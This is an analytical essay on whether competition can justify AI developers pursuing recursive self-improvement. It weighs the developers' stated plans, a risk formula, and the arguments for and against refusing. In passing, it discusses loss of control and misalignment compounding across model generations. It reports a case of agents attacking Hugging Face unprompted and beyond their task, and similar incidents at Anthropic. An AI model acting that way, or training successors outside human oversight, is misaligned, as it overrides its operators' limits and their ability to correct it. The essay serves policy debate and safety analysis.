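# Recursive self-improvement of AI systems: whether competition can justify pursuing it

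## What recursive self-improvement is and who is competing to reach it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build better ones. Some of the companies moving towards it also warn that it could leave people unable to control the results. A developer who shares that fear but goes ahead is adding to a danger it believes in. Stopping may not remove the danger, though, because a rival, perhaps a less careful one, can carry on and get there first.

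Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe much the same dilemma in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They argue that slowing AI development would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. The dilemma has since become more pressing. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because its own AI was helping with the research.

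Whether competition can justify a developer in pursuing recursive self-improvement depends partly on what its rivals are doing. That is hard to determine because people use the term for very different activities.

### The idea and why people fear it

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the process in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design machines better than itself, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit: the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better than the last at AI research in particular for the chain to continue.

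In 2026, Anthropic defined RSI as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. This is a lower standard than Good's, whose machine already outdoes people at everything before the process starts. Anthropic's system only has to be good at building AI and could remain mediocre at law or plumbing, which is one reason people who would dismiss Good's machine as remote can still take RSI seriously as a near-term prospect.

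RSI also need not produce an explosion. An intelligence explosion is a period in which RSI makes AI progress much faster with each generation, and whether one occurs depends on how strongly each gain feeds into the next. Ord starts from a standard simple model in which a system's capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^r, where k is a constant and r represents the returns to capability. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord says something would stop the real process before then, but the curve could still fit a long and dramatic stretch of progress. He also allows for less dramatic outcomes, in which RSI only multiplies the pace of progress by a fixed amount or the gains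 fizzle out.

The fear of RSI rests on two further concepts, alignment and loss of control. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A misaligned chatbot can do harm, but its developer can usually withdraw it and train another. If a misaligned system trains its successor, its faults may pass to that successor. Anthropic acknowledges rare misalignment in today's models and warns that it could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. This could happen without malice, but Ord adds a deliberate route, in which a single unaligned AI corrupts all the systems after it.

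Speed makes both routes worse. Ord expects RSI to accelerate capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's ability to respond. More hopefully, well-aligned models might find solutions to the alignment problem that people have missed. Anthropic says the fate of alignment under full automation is among the things it is least certain about. Researchers at Meta called building self-improving AI "fraught with danger for humankind", as Clark reported in *Import AI 437*, and proposed that people and AI systems improve AI together instead.

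### Three stages under one name

In AI-assisted research, people set the direction and AI systems do part of the work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. AI systems now write much more of that code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic cautions that counting lines of code rewards quantity over quality.

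The next stage begins when an AI runs whole experiments. In Anthropic's clearest example, from April 2026, the company asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when people train it on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings, and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The result is impressive, but most research problems lack such a clear score.

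In full RSI, the last stage, an AI designs and trains its successor without human involvement. Nobody has publicly shown this. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

AI systems still fall short of RSI partly because it requires such a broad range of skills. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), a benchmark of autonomous AI research, treats RSI as a set of skills ranging from working on a model's architecture and algorithms to finding and selecting its training data. Some of that work happens away from the computer. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

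The remaining gap between current models and recursive self-improvement is judgement about what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. Choosing moments where the human did badly favoured the models. In a check on 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

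The stages have no sharp boundaries. According to the blog post *2027*, researchers in October 2026 gave ten AI agents a base language model and a budget for experiments, and all ten turned it into a working assistant. The best assistant, built by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed 76% of the gap between the base model and a reference model already trained to follow instructions, in the median case. So an AI can already train a model largely by itself in a test that people set up. But Astra did not complete the loop of self-improvement, because it built an assistant from a supplied model rather than a more capable version of itself.

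Much of the public argument about RSI comes from treating these stages as one. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said that RSI "in the broadest sense" was already happening, a remark reported in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. A few months later, Anthropic wrote of RSI that "we are not there yet". I see no contradiction, because Hubinger was counting AI-assisted research as RSI, while Anthropic meant full RSI.

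Ord deliberately uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, a representative of a startup that pursues RSI reserved the term for a process that automates the ideas, their implementation and their validation. The representative said that asking an AI to make some other system better is "just improvement".

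The choice of definition matters to the moral argument. The claim "our rivals are already doing it" is true of AI-assisted research and increasingly true of AI running whole experiments, but as far as outsiders can tell, it is false of full RSI. A developer who cites rivals' AI-assisted research to excuse a plan for full RSI is conflating two different activities. Critics can make the reverse mistake by describing programmers who use a coding assistant as if they had handed all their research over to AI. Because the change from one stage to the next is gradual, a developer may also never face one clear decision to begin full RSI. It can hand over one more kind of task each month, with each step looking much like the one before.

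### What the developers have declared

OpenAI has the most specific schedule. In September 2026 it announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

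OpenAI is much less definite about whether it should reach RSI. In the same month, it said publicly that rapid RSI is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely and keep the resulting systems aligned. It still values the goal, arguing that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. According to *2027*, in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it released with that rating. "High" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

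Anthropic has named no date for full RSI and says that it is not inevitable. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. In mid-2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could create its own successor without human involvement. In October, according to *2027*, he brought his forecast forward to 2027. These are personal predictions, not company targets, but rivals can infer something from them about what he expects to see at Anthropic.

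In October, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Both were describing researchers and models working together, so their claims fit the earlier stages. Elon Musk made a stronger claim for xAI, saying in March that full automation of model improvement might come by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has instead promised a "humanist superintelligence" that works within limits and without a high degree of autonomy.

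Some startups are built entirely around RSI. Drew reported in *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on Recursive Self-Improvement* that Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, raised $650 million and wants to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs". Discovery Loop plans to use its automated research system to improve its own AI first. Such startups would have little left to offer if they gave up full RSI, whereas a large company could in principle still sell chatbots and coding tools.

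All these declarations need some discounting because they reach investors and recruits as well as the public. The academic Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" alongside "very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account. Independent information is scarce. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, presented an October report in TIME as a rare look at how the companies are working to build self-improving AI. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the leading companies have automated, how much computing they give to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements came from an AI's ideas. A developer that says its rivals are pursuing full RSI therefore relies heavily on what those rivals choose to announce.

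### What the competitive pressure consists of

Money is the most visible part of the competition. Programmers pay a lot for access to the best coding models, and Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter *AI #190*. Customers who pay for the strongest model have a reason to switch when another company has it. Investors add to the pressure to stay ahead. Fortune (2026) noted in June that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A valuation that large depends on the belief that the company will stay ahead. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* made the same point about the whole industry in 2025.

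AI developers are also constrained by a shortage of top researchers. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to hire researchers away from its rivals. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research suggested that the researchers behind the biggest innovations might number only in the double digits. RSI could ease that shortage, because a company with an AI as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. Each developer therefore has a reason to want automation apart from what its rivals are doing.

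Countries are competing as well as companies. South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap with American ones as Anthropic moved nearer to RSI. An American company that stopped would have to consider developers abroad as well as at home, so Anthropic says that a meaningful pause would have to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries.

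All of this would weigh less if the leader were years ahead. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its present capability, and the available figures are short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts open models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the strongest closed ones. Google and Meta both released models that they presented as competitive with the best in a single week of October. The crowd at the top is small, however. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, judged Thinking Machines Lab to be far from the frontier that same month, and noted that SSI, another well-known startup, had released no models at all. (The frontier is the capability of the strongest AI models in existence, released or not.)

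Comparisons between released models can also mislead, since companies may not have released their strongest ones. METR's review of Anthropic covered three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. A lead that looks like four months from outside could be longer, or a rival's unreleased work could have erased it. A lead of fixed length also represents more progress as development speeds up. If the pace doubles, a rival four months behind lacks what used to be eight months of progress. Ord expects RSI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind in this way, and so to make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

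## The case for building it because rivals will

Most arguments for going ahead with recursive self-improvement start from the idea that when a rival is only months behind, a developer that stops may delay it by only those few months and lose its say over what comes after. Proponents disagree about what a developer gains by continuing. Some say it makes a safer developer more likely to win, others that it gives the developer some influence over something that will happen anyway, and others that it helps democracies beat authoritarian states. Still others think people overstate the danger, so developers need no special justification for continuing.

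### The careful developer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company with colleagues from OpenAI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they left because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking their concerns seriously. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

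The argument is stronger than it first sounds because it doesn't depend entirely on winning. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how companies train, test and restrain their models, and that companies can copy what works for others. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

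Anthropic also makes the argument in reverse, by asking what would happen if a careful developer stopped. Its Responsible Scaling Policy links safeguards to levels of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to halt development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic loosened that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the companies with the poorest safeguards would set the pace for everyone, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to plan for, and it kept the passage in the policy's August version.

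### What the bet needs

The argument becomes easier to test as a formula. Suppose that somebody will certainly reach RSI, and let "risk" mean the chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of control. The formula has four quantities:

- pc is the risk if a careless developer wins.
- ps is the risk if the careful developer wins.
- q is the chance that taking part makes the careful developer win in the careless one's place.
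- d is the risk that taking part adds by making the whole race faster.

If the careful developer stays out, the total risk is simply pc. If it takes part, the total is

q × ps + (1 − q) × pc + d,

which is the same as pc − q(pc − ps) + d. Taking part therefore lowers the total risk only if **q(pc − ps) is greater than d**.

If, for illustration, pc = 30%, ps = 20% and q = 25%, the careful developer is a third less dangerous than its rival but changes the result of the race only one time in four. Joining therefore reduces total risk by 25% of 10 percentage points, or 2.5 points, from 30% to 27.5% before counting d. If the faster race adds more than 2.5 points, the careful developer has made the world more dangerous by joining, even though it is safer than its rival.

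Anthropic's critics and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agree that a leader's work adds to the danger, so d is above zero. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing also induces others to race. Estimating the size of d requires separate evidence, but on these numbers even a small value would matter.

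The formula leaves out the good example a careful developer can set, which is the part of the argument Amodei stresses most. Suppose that by taking part, the careful developer also lowers the risk from a careless winner by s. That adds (1 − q) × s to the gain. If s is 2 points, the extra gain is 1.5 points and the total is 4, so a good example could matter almost as much as winning. But a developer can set an example without leading. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place. A follower might keep much of s while adding less to d.

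### Whether the careful developer is safer

There is decent evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy, and that some companies added similar filters against help with biological weapons. *Could AI kill humans?*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that when Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators (outside reviewers with access close to an employee's), Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This evidence supports a value of s above zero, but it is less useful for estimating how large s is, since a company can copy a framework without becoming much safer, and Anthropic itself later dropped the strictest promise in the framework that others had copied.

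If the Race to the Top succeeds, it also weakens the rest of the formula, because the more rivals resemble Anthropic, the less it matters who wins. Anthropic can't claim both that its example has greatly improved the other leading companies and that they still differ from it enough to give it a strong reason to beat them. The rival it displaces might be OpenAI or Google, which already have similar frameworks, rather than the most reckless company in the field.

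The evidence on ps, the chance that Anthropic's own RSI would go badly, is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack was unrelated to their task. He acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes him explaining that imperfect filtering of broken training environments was partly to blame, and admitting that the company understands only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside its models.

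Remarks by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, support both sides. Amodei told CNN that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player. Coxon also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". These statements are compatible because the first is about the difference between pc and ps, and the second is about how high both are. If Anthropic is the most responsible company in the industry, ps is below pc, but we don't know by how much. If the true difference in the example is 5 points rather than 10, the gain falls to 1.25 points.

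A fairer test of a careful developer is how it applies its own rules when they become burdensome. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Meeting that definition would require the company to have better protection against theft and to monitor its AI development more closely. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the policy alongside METR's findings and thought Anthropic had already met the definition. Anthropic may have the better reading of it, but a company in a close race has a strong incentive to prefer the reading that gives it more time before the requirements apply.

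Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he believes it can be, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong. This seems to me the weakest point in the case, because the promise protects people only if warning signs appear early and clearly enough for a company under pressure to recognise them.

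### Working on the inevitable

Jeff Clune's argument goes further, because he defends a company whose declared purpose is self-improving AI. He co-founded the startup, Recursive Superintelligence, which Richard Socher leads. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he has lost sleep over those risks. He also co-authored a 2024 paper in *Science* that called for humanity to prioritise AI safety.

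His first reason is that the benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and create abundance without further damage to the natural world. His second is that "it's inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI", so the best thing he can do is help make it safe, and people who care about safety should be among those doing the work. His third is that self-improving methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have built several such tools, including Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates many different hostile prompts to find a model's weaknesses so that its developers can fix them.

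The first two reasons are partly in tension. If self-improving AI is inevitable, so are most of its benefits, including the cures, whether or not Clune works on it. He can take credit only for bringing them safely when others would not have, or for bringing them sooner. Bringing them sooner is worth a lot. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But d also measures faster arrival, so Clune would need to show that the lives saved by speed outweigh the extra risk from it, and his essay doesn't attempt this.

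The third reason is sound but limited. Tools like Rainbow Teaming are already useful on existing models, with people deciding what to look for. They are a good argument for AI-assisted safety research, but they do little to justify full recursive self-improvement because they don't require an AI to design its own successor.

The case therefore depends mostly on the forecast that others will build it anyway. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives the best version of this forecast. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. The economic and military rewards are enormous, and nobody has a way to enforce a ban. He concludes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast."

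The forecast that RSI will come anyway is quite plausible if a single company withdraws. It is much less secure if many people refuse to work on RSI, because their refusal is one of the things that would make it false. Elsewhere in the same essay Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Belief in inevitable RSI could be self-fulfilling in a similar way, since each talented person who joins because they think it is coming anyway makes it come a little faster. The effect would be strongest if fewer than 100 researchers are behind the biggest innovations, as Tom Davidson suggested, because individual choices could then change when RSI arrives.

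By November, Amodei was also treating full RSI as preventable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", and he asked Congress for a speed limit to stop it. He would have no reason to ask for such a law if he thought full RSI was inevitable. He regards powerful AI as inevitable, but a developer can't cite that view to justify full RSI.

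The formula assumes that somebody will certainly reach RSI, and even small doubts about that matter a great deal. With the earlier numbers, if there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody reaches RSI when the careful developer stays out, and no such chance when it joins, the risk from staying out is 90% of 30%, or 27%. That is below the 27.5% risk from taking part, even if d is zero.

One way to tell whether the claim that rivals will build RSI is a forecast or an excuse is to ask whether the person making it would stop if everyone else did. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Scott Alexander has asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it covered all the relevant parties. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. Only the first of these reasons is about rivals.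 Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if everyone joined. If so, competition isn't his real justification. Clune would also have a reason to go ahead even if there were no rivals, since he thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Both men might be right about that, but they would then need to defend RSI on its merits.

### Getting there before an authoritarian state

Amodei's case against stopping relies heavily on his claim, made in January, that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if every company in the democratic world stopped. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

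Amodei told CNN that if the democracies go too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June, he imagined a nation with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in its data centres, able to put 10 million to work on military strategy, another 10 million on weapons research and so on. A country without such AI, or even three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. AI might also allow a government to make repression permanent. This is the most serious point, because an authoritarian victory could then be as hard to reverse as a loss of control. A democracy that slowed down to avoid one irreversible disaster might suffer the other.

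He wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to their adversaries, but he does not conclude that democracies should go as fast as they can. Denying chips to the adversaries would slow them and give the democracies a lead they could use to build more carefully.

The argument needs several things to be true at once. Writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims:

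- AI could in principle give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Racing for it is still the best option once other countries react.

Mateusz mostly disputes the third claim. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Advocates of racing reply that RSI would produce a much larger advantage, but nobody knows what RSI requires or where its limits lie. It could produce AI that is powerful enough to escape control but not to give the United States a decisive advantage over China.

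The fourth claim also has problems. Mateusz found little evidence in early 2025 that China was seeking domination through AI, and warned that an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win. This evidence is getting old. Chinese developers have since worked hard to close the gap with American companies, and attitudes have hardened. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook". Still, trying to catch up with American companies is very different from planning to dominate the world, and China might accept a different agreement even if it distrusts this proposal.

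The argument also does not easily justify what any particular company does. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Those leads are well short of the three years in his comparison with swordsmen, although each month would matter more if progress were faster. The small gaps between American developers also mean that if Anthropic stopped, other American companies would probably still be ahead of China. The national argument requires some democratic country to stay ahead, so it mainly supports government policy on chips, security and alliances, not a company's race against a rival in the same city. Amodei partly accepts this, since he thinks a common legal framework can manage the race between companies within democracies.

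The argument also applies more to some dangers than to others. A democracy's victory reduces the risk that a dictator will misuse AI, but it does much less about loss of control, because an AI that nobody can correct won't serve the democracy that built it. The more a developer worries about loss of control, the less a democracy's victory should reassure it. Amodei is uneasy even about misuse, and said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. Asked whether the United States should slow down if China would not, he called it "the toughest dilemma".

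### No special restraint

President Donald Trump does not seem to find it a dilemma. In September he rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. He makes the national argument without the worry about what the winner has built. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, could have given Congress a fuller argument, but according to thezvi's *AI #197*, he reportedly testified mostly that he did not know or recall.

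Part of the case for building rests on past predictions about AI's dangers. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and civilisation survived. The column argues that people who were wrong then should present evidence before they restrict a whole industry.

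Another part of the case is that restraint benefits large companies, because they can afford lawyers and shape the standards while their smaller competitors cannot. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei would let the incumbents write the rules, and complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls for the law to punish harmful uses of AI and protect startups' ability to compete.

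The best objection to special rules for RSI comes from Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI but was giving his own views. In Hyperdimensional, he worries that fear of RSI could "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI", something the field has done for years. He compares this to parts of the climate movement going from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. Rules written in that spirit could hold back medicine and economic growth for little gain in safety.

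Ball is right about AI-assisted research, but he does not extend the point to full RSI. He thinks letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight is a bad idea, and he supports laws to prevent it. The Andreessen Horowitz plan also includes protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. Even the more careful opponents of restraint want some limits, and the dispute with them is largely over where to set them.

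Punishing harmful use works when there is a user to punish and time to do it afterwards. RSI could produce harm that no user intended and that nobody can undo. The GPT-2 example is a fair reason not to trust every alarm, but AI systems have changed more since then than the warnings about them. GPT-2 could write plausible text, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into targets of their own choosing. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His timing may well be wrong, but the Hugging Face attack has already happened, and the companies need an answer to it that doesn't depend on how GPT-2 turned out.

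If RSI carried almost no risk, rivals would not matter. With pc at 1%, for example, a careful developer would have little risk to reduce, and hurrying would do little harm. People who think the risk is this low don't need to argue that somebody else will build it anyway.

### Who makes the estimates

Nearly everyone who makes these arguments has a financial interest in them. Amodei says in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, reaching $9–10 billion. The company listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Clune has a startup, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups.

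Hot Air takes a cynical view of Anthropic, arguing that Amodei's rules would depend on auditors and institutions with ties to the company and its backers, so the warnings serve the business. A government should address that concern when it chooses auditors, but it has no bearing on whether RSI is dangerous. Some of what Anthropic has done also counts against the cynical view. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

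A subtler distortion worries me more, because it requires no dishonesty. A company that wants to take part will easily believe that its rivals are careless, that it is careful, that it has a good chance of winning and that its work hardly speeds up the race. Each belief pushes the formula's result toward taking part. In the example, an error of a few percentage points is enough to reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate these risks that precisely. Several companies can also reason this way at the same time, each believing that it is the careful one.

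Anthropic acknowledges the pressure. According to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, it repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. In January Amodei called the money to be made from AI "the trap", because it makes restraint so hard to impose. But knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and the obvious remedy is to have someone without a stake check the estimates. Anthropic partly did this when it gave METR 11 weeks of access to its internal data, sharing more than METR had expected. It then redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much Claude was speeding up Anthropic's research. Rodriguez reports that METR admitted readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

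## The case for refusing even if rivals go ahead

A developer that cannot trust its own estimate of the danger could refuse regardless of it. Jacob Coxon, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and others oppose starting full RSI given current knowledge of AI. Some opponents think the danger is so great that it hardly matters who achieves RSI first. Others think a developer has no right to risk everyone's lives, even if somebody else would do it anyway.

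### Who would refuse, and what

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his resignation thread, he discussed why people build something they fear. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly", so they think they must do it themselves. He did not dispute their view of rivals, but he argued that trying to solve alignment in a hurry "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". By this standard, a developer would have to show that an agreement is out of reach before it could cite its rivals as a justification.

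By November he was blunter, saying outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut that "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI," according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Six days earlier he had asked for a pause on the most advanced models in 2027 so that competitors could catch up, as Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic* (2026) reports. He would therefore have Anthropic give up the lead that it should protect according to the careful-developer argument.

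Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the resignation by saying Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that his figure is a personal estimate and that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower. Hubinger takes the danger seriously, as Coxon does, but he chose to stay at Anthropic.

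Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause on giant AI experiments. The institute's *Statement* (2026) concedes that nobody heeded it. He told the Associated Press, in a story run by the Los Angeles Times, that RSI is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He still favors some AI, and argued on the institute's podcast for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control. That makes refusal less of a sacrifice, because such tools might still produce some of the cures Jeff Clune hopes for, only later.

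Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everybody will die, because those methods give developers no reliable way to choose the goals a system ends up with. A careful winner would then be about as deadly as a careless one, so beating a careless rival would achieve almost nothing. This argument requires near certainty of catastrophe, but no special moral principle. If the probability were closer to Hubinger's estimate, a careful developer could still hope to reduce the risk by winning.

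Scientists from several countries agreed on a narrower limit in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement counts building a new system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

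The Beijing rule requires human assistance as well as approval, so full RSI would break it even if a company's board had signed off. But a company could probably get round the rule by keeping a person somewhere in the process. The scientists also proposed it as a way for countries to coordinate, and did not say what a developer should do once a rival has broken it.

Someone can refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI) without predicting doom. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes an October workshop where he and others had to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. One person could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The rest filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from better computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

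Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, while others pictured an AI whose thinking no human could follow. He concludes that people do not yet know how to think coherently about the question, and that nobody can call RSI safe until they understand its risks. This is the most defensible argument for refusal because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely disaster is. The refusal would also end if understanding improved, which makes it easier for a developer to accept than a permanent ban.

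### What researchers in the field think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people said it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement.

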